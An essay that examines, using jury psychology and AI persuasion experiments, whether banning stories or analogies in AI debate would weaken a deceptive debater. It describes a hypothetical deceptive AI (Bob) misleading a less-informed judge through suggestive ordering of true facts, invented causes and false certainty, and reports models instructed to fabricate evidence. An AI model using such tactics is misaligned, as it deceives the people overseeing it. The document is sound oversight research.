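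Readers of analogies similarly misremember inferences as part of the text. The 1988 result suggests that jurors construct stories without being asked to explain themselves, but it does not show that the stories determine their verdicts. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) that people could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

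People construct stories even from materials that do not contain one. Hastie asked 20 students to read about a lawsuit against a large corporation and think aloud while deciding whether it should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three worked through the legal requirements, and two did something else. None organized the evidence into arguments for and against, and only one considered everything the law required. The students linked the events in their stories by inferring the company's motives, and those who found it liable usually blamed corporate greed.

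A deceptive debater could exploit this habit without telling a story. In a debate about the Johnson case, the debater might mention the quarrel and then the knife, and leave the judge to imagine the trip home. Both statements would be true, so the opponent would have no false sentence to quote. To prevent this, a ban on storytelling would also have to cover which facts a debater mentions and in what order.

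### The same evidence in a different order

To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie had to make one side's story easier to construct without changing the evidence. In a second experiment published in 1988, they recorded 50 statements for the prosecution in the Johnson case and 50 for the defense. Participants heard each side's statements either in story order, which followed the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, which followed the sequence of testimony at the trial. The prosecution always went first.

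The 130 participants, all college students, chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows the percentage in each group who chose murder.

| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. It raised the prosecution's chance of winning by 15 percentage points when the defense used witness order and by 28 when the defense used story order. It raised the defense's chance by 32 points when the prosecution used witness order and by 19 when the prosecution used story order.

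This supports premise 1 more strongly than the transportation experiments do, because the students in every group heard the same statements. In a later experiment that also varied how easily people could construct a story, Pennington and Hastie found that participants remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, even though their verdicts differed. This counts against the alternative explanation that story order affects verdicts by making evidence easier to remember.

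When both sides used the same order, most of the effect disappeared. The guilty rate was 59% when both sides used story order and 63% when both used witness order. With about 32 students in each group, that is a difference of one or two people.

These four groups match the four conditions for testing a ban. Nobody knows for certain which verdict was right, but the table shows what judge accuracy would have been in either case.

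| Judge accuracy | If Johnson was guilty of murder | If he was not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side in story order | 63% | 37% |
| Only the honest side | 78% | 69% |
| Only the deceptive side | 31% | 22% |
| Both sides | 59% | 41% |
| Deceptive advantage | 17 points | −17 points |
| Effect of requiring witness order | gain of 4 points | loss of 4 points |

Story order helped the defense more than the prosecution, whether or not the defense was right, so the deceptive advantage changes sign. A single case can't show whether story order generally favors false answers. The 47-point gap between 78% and 31% is a poor guide to a ban's effect because it compares conditions in which only one side used story order. Witness order also only approximates a ban, since the students could still construct a story from it with more effort.

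Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, which fits the model badly. If confidence depends on uniqueness, two good stories should have made them less sure. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this result but take it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. These students split 59% to 41%, so at least 41% of them were wrong, whichever verdict was right.

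Hastie reports two unpublished experiments on how lawyers present a case. In the first, 75% of participants voted to convict when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it introduced the defense's. Apparently no group heard a neutral opening statement, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from each story. In the second, conviction rates were 48% to 54% with a weak defense story and 42% to 45% with no defense story. That difference was not statistically reliable, but it gives no sign that a weak story helps the defense more than offering none.

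### One final judgment or many small ones

People may not need a story if they judge each piece of evidence as it arrives. They can start with an opinion and adjust it a little each time, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. In a simple version,

new rating = old rating + *w* × (value of the new item − old rating),

where *w* is how much weight the new item gets. Suppose a juror starts at 50 on a scale of guilt from 0 to 100, and *w* is one half. An incriminating item worth 90 moves the rating to 70, and an item worth 10 that favors the defendant then moves it to 40. If the same items come in the opposite order, the rating goes from 50 to 30 and then to 60. The juror leans towards whichever side spoke last, an error known as a recency effect.

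Pennington and Hastie compared the two ways of judging in experiments published in 1992. When participants gave one judgment at the end of the case, the story model described their reasoning better than Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, or anchoring and adjustment, in which people revise a running judgment. Anchoring and adjustment described participants' ratings well when they gave one after each block of evidence. Whether a story was complete mattered more when the task encouraged participants to construct one.

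*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) found a similar difference. In the study, 159 people read a case with four pieces of evidence on each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman whose convictions for murdering her two sons were later overturned. Among people who rated the probability of guilt after every piece, the final rating averaged 67% when the prosecution went last and 48% when the defense did. Among people who saw each side's evidence all at once, the order of the sides made no reliable difference.

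In a second study, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and then saw all of the second side's evidence at once. The final ratings were 61% when the prosecution went last and 55% when the defense did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recency effect therefore seems to come from rating the latest evidence one piece at a time.

Qiao and Lagnado did not design their studies to decide between the two models. The story model predicts that people who judge the case as a whole will ignore the order of the two sides, but someone who simply added up all the evidence would ignore it too.

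They also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Bayes' rule turns these answers into a prediction of how far each person should change their mind. People who judged the evidence piece by piece ended up close to these predictions. People who judged each side's evidence as a whole, and heard the defense last, gave an average rating of 50% when their own answers implied 63%. Judging the evidence as a whole protected people from the effect of order but made their ratings less consistent with their own probabilities.

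Another pair of studies found that the order of evidence can sway people even when they give only a final judgment. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, gave a total of 553 people a case about money stolen from a company safe. The side whose evidence came last had an advantage, whether or not participants had to say halfway through which way they were leaning. Unlike a debate judge with a transcript, participants could not reread the evidence, which may have made the last items more influential.

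Engel and colleagues also tested whether people change their view of the evidence to suit the verdict. Before seeing the case, participants judged similar facts in everyday situations. For example, they judged how far to trust an eyewitness who was 99% sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. After giving a verdict, they rated the facts again, and their ratings had moved towards their verdict, which psychologists call a coherence shift. This shift could mislead anyone who asks a debate judge to explain a decision, because the judge may sincerely report that the evidence was stronger than it had seemed at first.

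Designers of AI debates could ask the judge for a rating after every speech. This might make judges rely less on a story, but it could also give the last speaker an advantage, which running the debate twice with the order reversed would help cancel. Rating after every speech would not ensure that judges recognize bad evidence, though. *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data impacts juror verdicts* found that people give flimsy types of evidence about as much weight as better ones.

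### Whether true stories sound truer

Stories would do less harm if people could recognize the true ones. For *Reconstructing Reality in the Courtroom* (1981), an early book on stories in criminal trials, the political scientists Lance Bennett and Martha Feldman had students tell stories, some true and some invented, and asked other students which ones they believed. The listeners could not reliably tell which stories were true. They were less likely to believe a story whose parts were poorly connected, whether or not it was true.

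Bennett and Feldman concluded from this and their observations of trials that verdicts depend on how plausible a story is, not necessarily on whether it is true. The law firm Duane Morris accepts this in a series on trial advocacy, but adds that most trials do not offer jurors a simple choice between two opposite versions of events.

The students' task was harder than a juror's in one way, because they had no documents to compare the story with and no opponent to question it. But the storytellers were amateurs with no training in deceiving people, which made the task easier. Lie-detection research has found similar results with far more people. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people who had judged whether someone was lying. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

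The wording of an account can also make it seem more accurate than it is. The Psychonomic Society's *Truth is in the words of the beholder* describes research in which readers compared two accounts of someone's memory of the same event. Their judgments of accuracy depended on the language of the accounts, and not necessarily on how accurate the accounts were.

If true and false stories are equally convincing, storytelling is what Scott Alexander calls a symmetric weapon. It could still make judges less accurate, but only on questions where the evidence would have helped them do better than chance.

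### Doubts about the story model

The model describes how jurors put a story together, but Connor Desai and Lagnado object in *That's not the whole story* that it does not explain how jurors assess a witness's credibility or how a doubtful witness affects the story. In *Coherence and Credibility in the Story-Model of Jurors' Decision-Making* (2019), Marion Vorms and David Lagnado ask whether imagining the events drives jurors' evaluation of the evidence. Jurors might instead decide that a witness is honest and accept the story because that witness told it.

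One way to include credibility is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of the claims in a case, such as that Johnson went home and that his neighbor is honest, with probabilities attached to the links between them. If the neighbor contradicts herself, the probability that she is honest falls, and so does the probability that Johnson went home. Desai, Reimers and Lagnado found in *Consistency and credibility in legal reasoning* that inconsistent testimony changed how people rated the witness's credibility and the defendant's guilt. A Bayesian network fitted the participants' judgments well.

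A juror can still use a story to decide which claims belong in the diagram. Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiments also suggest that the two processes interact, because the effect of evidence about credibility depended on how easily people could construct a story.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend the relative plausibility theory, which holds that courts compare the explanations each side offers instead of calculating a probability. On this theory, the side with the better explanation wins a civil case. In a criminal case, a jury should convict only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and no plausible explanation in which the defendant is innocent. The theory is compatible with much of the story model but adds detail about how strong a story has to be.

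Other research describes jurors more favorably than readers might expect from the 45% figure. Bornstein and Greene (2011) conclude in *Jury Decision Making* that trial evidence influences verdicts more than anything else does. They also report that jurors pay attention to witnesses' credibility, and that judges agree with juries in roughly 75% to 80% of cases.

That agreement is reassuring only if judges tend to be right, and Bornstein and Greene stress that usually nobody can check. DNA or a later confession only rarely reveals the truth. This limits all the research on jurors as evidence about AI debate, because it can show that order or plausibility changes a verdict, but seldom whether the change made the verdict less accurate.

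Most of the experiments also leave out jury deliberation. Reardon's *Jury decision making and the Story Model* combined story order with different styles of deliberation. Among participants from the community, story order helped the prosecution as expected when deliberation focused on the evidence. When deliberation focused on reaching a verdict, participants unexpectedly formed more consistent stories for the prosecution after hearing the defense's evidence in story order. The consistency of the stories did predict some judgments of guilt, which partly supports the model. The results also suggest that the 47-point gap among students who decided alone may not carry over to real juries.

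In the volume edited by Klein and colleagues, Pennington and Hastie say their story model should not apply to a choice between lottery tickets, to a few unrelated pieces of evidence, or to a diagnosis that a doctor recognizes immediately. Many debate questions are about a proof or a chemical reaction and involve no one with a motive, so the judge may have no story to construct.

However, people sometimes use stories where they don't belong. Pennington and Hastie describe Christopher Riesbeck's research on how people reason about economic questions, such as how a rise in interest rates would affect the federal deficit. Riesbeck proposed that experts trace the links between economic quantities, while novices think about what the people involved want. The novices' approach is much like the way people understand a story, and it fails because too many people's goals interact in an economy. The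 judge in an AI debate, who knows less than the debaters, may resemble the novices.

### When coherence is a sign of truth

A true account cannot contradict itself, so a contradiction in a story is good evidence that something in it is false. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the story is true, since a careful liar can also avoid contradictions.

Completeness can make a story less likely to be true. Suppose a story has five parts, each with a 90% chance of being true independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 59%. Leaving out Johnson's motive would make the murder story less satisfying but more likely to be correct in every detail. A juror who prefers the complete version, as the psychological rule that Pennington and Hastie describe would predict, may be breaking a rule of probability. However, an added detail that the evidence supports can make the rest of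 the story more probable.

Agreement between sources is more informative, provided the sources are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Johnson went home for the knife, and each of two witnesses has an 80% chance of reporting correctly whether he did. If one witness says he went home, the probability rises to 80%. If the other independently says the same, it rises to 94%. But if the second witness is only repeating the first, it stays at 80%, even though the two statements fit together equally well.

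A debater chooses every detail of the story they tell, so the fact that the details agree is little evidence that they are true. The story is like testimony from a witness who repeats someone else. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* argues that some typical features of narrative are at odds with the search for truth in court, and that trials should encourage more systematic analysis.

A coherent story is stronger evidence of the truth when a false story would be hard to tell equally well. Suppose true stories are coherent 95% of the time, and a skilled deceptive debater can make a false story coherent 90% of the time. Hearing a coherent story should then raise a judge's confidence in it from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the story must also fit 20 documents that the opponent picked. If true stories still pass 95% of the time but the deceptive debater's false stories pass only 20% of the time, a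 story that passes should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 83%.

Irving and colleagues relied on something like this when they argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their argument is most convincing when the judge can check the facts and the opponent decides which ones the story has to explain. Both conditions may hold in a dispute about whether a contract was signed before a payment left the bank. They may not hold when the dispute is about why Johnson was carrying a knife, because the documents could fit either motive.

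## Whether an opponent's rebuttal undoes a misleading analogy or story

In most of the experiments on analogies and stories, participants saw no rebuttal. Readers of the story about the murder at the mall did not hear from a criminologist, and nobody told readers of the phone story that almost any phone could have summoned help to the mountain. A debater always has an opponent, and a misleading analogy or story does little harm if a good reply cancels its effect. Premise 3 of the case for a ban is that the deceptive side still has an advantage after the reply.

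### Three replies to a false analogy

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Studies have generally found no difference in arthritis between people who crack their knuckles and people who don't, so Alice, the honest debater, argues that it is harmless. Bob says that a knuckle is a kind of hinge, and a door hinge wears out if someone works it hard every day.

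Alice can deny that the two cases are alike, accept that they are alike but point out a difference that matters, or offer an analogy that leads to the opposite conclusion.

| Reply | What Alice says | What Bob can say back |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the likeness | The noise comes from a gas bubble in the joint fluid, not from surfaces grinding together | The bubble might still damage the joint |
| Name a relevant difference | Living tissue repairs itself, and a hinge can't | Cartilage repairs itself very slowly |
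| Offer a rival analogy | A runner's leg bones take thousands of jolts a week and grow stronger | Bone is not cartilage |

The first two replies remove Bob's support for his conclusion but don't show that the conclusion is false, since cracking could cause arthritis in some way unrelated to hinges. The rival analogy gives the judge a reason to expect the opposite, but Bob can attack it in the same ways. All three replies depend on facts about joints that the judge may not know. Alice's best argument is the studies, which don't rely on an analogy.

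Alice should attack the conclusion as well as the hinge. The students in Blanchette and Dunbar's experiments often remembered an inference after forgetting the analogy it came from, and a judge who has forgotten the hinge won't connect the inference with Alice's reply.

### The cost of answering with an analogy

In *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, Bryan Whaley studied analogies that people use to refute an opponent. In 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz suggested that the administration might seek a quick vote on military aid if the cease-fire in Nicaragua broke down. House Speaker Jim Wright compared this to discussing divorce terms during a wedding. Whaley argues that such a remark both makes a case against the proposal and makes whoever proposed it look foolish.

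Audiences seem to hold the second part against the speaker. In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), participants received one of four messages containing a rebuttal analogy, or the same message with the rebuttal expressed without an analogy. They considered the speaker less ethical and less competent when the message used an analogy. Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, made the same kind of comparison and found that people also liked the speaker less. Attitudes towards the message did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the analogy damaged the speaker's reputation without detectably making the message more persuasive.

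Blair and colleagues, by contrast, found that justifying a policy with a historical analogy improved a president's reputation for competence. Ridicule may explain the difference, since Wright was mocking someone and a president who brings up Munich is not. Alice might therefore avoid the penalty if she mentioned the runner's bones without implying that Bob is an idiot.

Rebuttal analogies can answer any kind of argument, so these experiments don't show whether they work especially well against another analogy, though they might. Someone who thinks of a resistor as an obstacle in a pipe may need to picture a crowd at two gates, because being told that the pipe analogy is misleading doesn't tell them what to imagine instead.

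### The warehouse fire

People who learn that part of a story is false often go on reasoning as if it were true, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 81 students short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some students later read that this report was wrong and the closet had been empty. Some of them then read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

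The students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The table shows the average number of their answers that relied on each explanation, and how often they mentioned the paint or gas as if it had really been there.

| What students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson | Mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
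| Paint and gas, then a report that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, then signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. Students who also read about the rags relied on the paint and gas much less, almost as little as students who had never heard of them. But they still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as everyone else who had read about it, so the alternative did not completely remove the false claim from their thinking.

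Johnson and Seifert argue that people hold on to a false cause because their account of the event would have a gap without it. Another experiment in the same paper, with 61 students, supports this. Some of the students read that the paint and gas were on sale in a store across the street, where they could not easily have caused the fire. Most of these students remembered the materials, but on average they gave only 1.13 answers that relied on them, compared with 3.40 among students who read that the materials were in the closet and then that they were not.

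The students who kept blaming the paint and gas had some reason to. The fire produced explosions and toxic fumes, which are odd in a building full of stationery, and the denial did not explain them. An honest debater who says only that the closet was empty also leaves the judge without an explanation for the explosions and fumes.

The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. In the best-known version, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found a difference of 1.52 standard deviations between students who had read the retracted claim and students who had not. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and found a difference of 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. Their participants divided 60 points among possible explanations. Those who had read the retracted claim gave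 21.7 points to the paint and gas, and the others gave 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even split.

Laurent and colleagues also discuss experiments from 2019 in which Connor Desai and Reimers changed the comparison group. People in the new group never read the original claim, but they read that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. They referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Perhaps the denial alone was enough to make them suspect paint and gas. Or perhaps the correction worked completely, and people suspect paint and gas about that often anyway. The first possibility would worry a newspaper editor deciding whether to report a rumor, but it matters less to Alice, because the judge has already read the claim in Bob's speech.

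### Corrections told as stories

A correction that has to supply another cause might work better as a story. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020) tested this in *You don't have to tell a story!*, which reports three experiments with 2,279 Americans. Other researchers reviewed the plan before the experiments began.

In the first experiment, 770 people read news reports that contained a false claim, such as that arsonists had started a wildfire. In the plain correction, an investigation had found that a rotten power pole had fallen and brought down a live power line. In the story version, a fire chief inspected the scene, found the pole, noticed the rot and worked out what had happened. Participants relied on the false claim equally little after either version, whether they answered questions a minute later or two days later. The data were 12 to 18 times more likely if the format made no difference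 than if it did.

Both versions worked well. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that they removed about four-fifths of the false claim's influence.

The second experiment used real misconceptions, including the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. One version of the correction told the story of the scientist who drank the bacteria, and the other simply gave the evidence. Again, the format made no difference to how much the 776 participants changed their beliefs. In the third, Ecker and colleagues recruited 733 conservatives and corrected claims they expected conservatives to favor, such as that everyone should eat red meat. The stories did not lower resistance to these unwelcome corrections, as stories are supposed to do. After two days, people who had read the story version relied on the misconceptions slightly more than those who had read the plain version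 when answering related questions. That may be because the plain version was a little more informative, as readers in a pilot study thought.

These results favor a ban on stories. In the wildfire reports, both corrections named the power line as the cause, so the plain one supplied the missing explanation as well as the story did. A plain version of the same point persuaded people just as well, as it had with the rebuttal analogies.

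### Information that people know is false

Supplying another cause won't always be enough, because people also use false information that their account of events doesn't need. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students act as trial judges and listen to reports of two robberies. A man and a woman took turns reading each report. The researchers told the students in advance which speaker was telling the truth and that the other was reading false statements from unrelated cases. The false statements made one robber look worse, for instance by suggesting that he laughed as he left, and made the other look better.

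The students judged a robber about half a standard deviation more severely when the false statements made him look worse, even when nothing distracted them. The robbery makes sense whether or not the robber laughed, so the students were not using the false statements to fill a gap in the story. In a later experiment, Pantazi and colleagues found that people were better at setting false statements aside when they came in a list than in a connected narrative. That supports premise 3 for stories in particular.

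Professional judges made the same mistake. When 42 of them heard these reports, they later remembered 25% of the false statements as true but only 5% of the true statements as false. They proposed average sentences of 2.3 years for the robber whom the false statements made look worse and 1.2 years for the other robber. The analysis excluded 13 of the 41 sentences proposed for the other robber as outliers. The real gap was probably smaller, because the excluded sentences were almost certainly long ones, given that the rest averaged little more than a year. In a companion experiment with 71 students, warning some of them that they would have to justify their judgments on camera did not help, so requiring a debate judge to give reasons may not help either.

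A more precise correction might undo a misleading story. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) showed 373 people a video, gave some of them misinformation, and debriefed some of them afterwards. About a week later, some of the debriefed participants still endorsed the misinformation. In a second study of 439 people, a fuller debriefing that named and described the false information eliminated its effect. But these participants had watched the video themselves, so they may have had a true memory to return to. A debate judge has nothing comparable unless the debaters quote from a source the judge can read.

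### How closely an opponent's reply resembles a correction

Alice can reply in her next speech, whereas many laboratory corrections come several pages after the false claim, but replying sooner may not help her much. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students the warehouse reports and put the correction either immediately after the false claim or six reports later. Students relied on the paint and gas in an average of 4.0 answers after an immediate correction and 3.5 after a delayed one, compared with 1.3 if they had never read the claim. However, this correction was a bare denial, and the students were not allowed to reread it, whereas a debate judge can reread Alice's reply.

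Authority is a bigger difference. In the experiment, a police investigator corrected the report about the closet, and nobody contradicted him. In a debate, Alice wants to win, and Bob can insist that the closet was full. Ecker and colleagues cite research showing that corrections work better when the source is more credible, so an opponent's reply may be weaker than a laboratory correction. They also cite evidence that adding detail and counterarguments helps, and Alice can provide both.

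The judge also knows from the start that one debater may be defending a false answer, which should encourage some caution, though probably not enough. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning that misinformation can keep influencing people after it is retracted made them rely less on a retracted claim, but they still relied on it somewhat.

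Finally, a judge has to answer the debate's question directly, while most of the evidence for continued influence comes from indirect questions. In Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment, two of the three groups read that paint and gas were in the closet, and only one of those two read a correction. Yet when all 61 students were asked what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint and gas. A false claim may therefore continue to affect a judge's reasoning without deciding the verdict.

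### What an honest debater could no longer say

A ban on stories would leave Alice with fewer stories to answer, but Bob could still assert a false cause. He could say "Gas cylinders in the closet made the fire worse", which isn't a story because it mentions nobody with an aim. The ban would, however, block Alice's best reply, that someone set the fire deliberately, perhaps for the insurance money, because that is a story. If the rules allowed her only to deny that there were any cylinders, she would have to use the reply that made almost no difference in the experiment.

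The same ban would help her in a debate about Ecker and colleagues' wildfire, where the false claim is arson and the true cause is a rotten pole. She can describe the pole without mentioning anyone's motives. So the ban's effect would depend on whether the true or the false account involves motives, which is unrelated to which debater is honest.

Alice may need a rival story even if Bob never tells one, because jurors build their own stories from the evidence. The best sign that one story can counter another comes from Pennington and Hastie's experiment with a stabbing trial. Putting one side's evidence in story order had a large effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the other side's evidence was in story order too.

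There is less evidence on how people respond to two contradictory stories. In *What if two involving stories contradict each other?*, 840 people read texts about social issues and, two weeks later, a text taking the opposite view. How much their attitudes changed between the two readings depended partly on how easily they tend to become absorbed in stories. A rival story may therefore work better on some judges than on others, though the gap between stories would be much shorter in a debate.

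A replacement cause doesn't have to be true, either. The gasoline-soaked rags drew students away from the paint and gas because they offered another explanation of the fire, and an invented explanation might draw a judge away from a true one. Bob can always invent a cause, but if investigators never found out what started the fire, Alice can only say that nobody knows, so Bob's explanation is the only one the judge hears.

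## What makes AI systems persuasive, and which bad arguments AI judges accept

A debater who can't tell stories or draw analogies can still make factual claims, including false ones. How much a ban would weaken a deceptive AI debater therefore depends on how AI systems persuade people. Several very large experiments have tested this, mostly by having an AI system talk to one person with no opponent present.

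### Eight persuasion strategies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each model tried to win a person over to an assigned political position, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

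For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other prompts with this one and shows how many fact-checkable claims the models made in the last of the three experiments.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Opinion change compared with the basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
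| Information | Lead with facts, data and research | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among several of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Give many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that people like the user agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
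| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first and help the user reflect | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. Storytelling did no better than the basic prompt, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of much more than half a point in either direction. Estimates of storytelling's effect in four separate sets of conversations ranged from −0.80 to +0.75, and none was statistically significant.

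Conversations under the storytelling prompt changed people's opinions by about 8 points, as did conversations under the basic prompt. But the basic prompt left models free to tell stories, so the comparison shows only that making stories the main tool added nothing. The quality of the stories may also have mattered, because the storytelling prompt required a model to open with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which in practice meant inventing that person. A debater who told a true and relevant story might do better.

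The information prompt also included the instruction to "use analogies to make abstract concepts concrete", so the experiment does not compare facts with analogies. Some of that prompt's 2.29-point advantage could have come from analogies. The debate prompt listed metaphors and appeals to history among the devices a model could use.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of the difference between prompts. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation across prompts was .77, but with only eight prompts, its true value could be anywhere from .09 to .99. However, the social norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was no more persuasive. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims directly, and the information prompt changed other things about the conversation.

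### More facts, and less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings of a sample of messages correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The information prompt made every model in the third experiment more persuasive and less accurate. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the result under the information prompt and the second is the average under the other prompts.

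| Model | Opinion change (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.4 / 8.5 | 10.9 / 2.9 | 84% / 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 15.5 / 10.5 | 22.3 / 8.3 | 72% / 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 15.4 / 11.8 | 27.8 / 9.4 | 62% / 78% |
| Grok-3 | 11.8 / 9.0 | 35.3 / 13.0 | 45% / 73% |

Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of how many inaccurate claims people heard per conversation. The March version of GPT-4o made about ten under the information prompt and about two under the other prompts. Grok-3 made about 19 under the information prompt.

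False claims may have been a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Grok-3 made about ten times as many inaccurate claims as the August version of GPT-4o, yet it was only slightly more persuasive. In analyses that held the total number of claims constant, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were less persuasive.

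The researchers also told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. People's opinions changed 0.73 points less than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested how persuasive heavy fabrication could be.

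These results are fairly encouraging on premise 2 of the case for a ban, which is about whether a device helps the false side more, because they give no sign that a false fact persuades people better than a true one. But they do not show that neither side of a debate has an advantage. A debater with a true answer can fill a speech with true claims, while one with a false answer may run out of them and start inventing, which people in this experiment apparently did not penalize much. The experiment also could not test whether anyone reached a false conclusion, because the positions were political opinions, which have no correct answer.

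Training for persuasion also lowered accuracy with one method but not with another. In the first method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the second method, the researchers trained Llama models to imitate successful conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but persuasion did not detectably improve.

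Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the best model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. AI debate also trains systems to persuade, but with an opponent that gains from exposing false claims.

### Does the advantage of facts hold up?

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same information prompt with newer models and found no overall advantage. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points a conversation added to the share of people who took the AI system's side.

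| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, whose effect fell sharply in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In the first experiment, for example, Claude's gain was 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

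The models still cited facts under the plain prompt. A newer model may already cite about as many facts as are useful, so asking for more may leave less room for other content. Another AI model rated 4,790 of the conversations and found more statistics and named sources under the information prompt, and more appeals to moral values under the plain one. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasiveness was most strongly linked to urging people to do something, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did especially often under the plain prompt.

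Two other correlations would matter in a debate if they were causal. Conversations changed opinions less when the AI system acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs, and also when it openly challenged the person. The first effect would give an advantage unrelated to storytelling to a deceptive debater, who can sound certain where an honest one often has to admit that the evidence is incomplete. But the AI systems may have argued more with people who were already resisting, and called for action from people who were already starting to agree. Also, a debater challenges an opponent rather than the judge.

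Changing what people do also seems to work differently from changing what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The information prompt was among the most effective of eight strategies at increasing support for a petition's cause but the least effective at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points. None of the eight was storytelling, although one tried to arouse emotion.

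A strategy's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on petition signing. One reason may be that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. A debate judge is closer to the first group, because the judge has to decide which answer is true but not act on it. Experiments on opinions are therefore probably the better guide to debate, and in the petition experiments, presenting facts was still effective at changing opinions.

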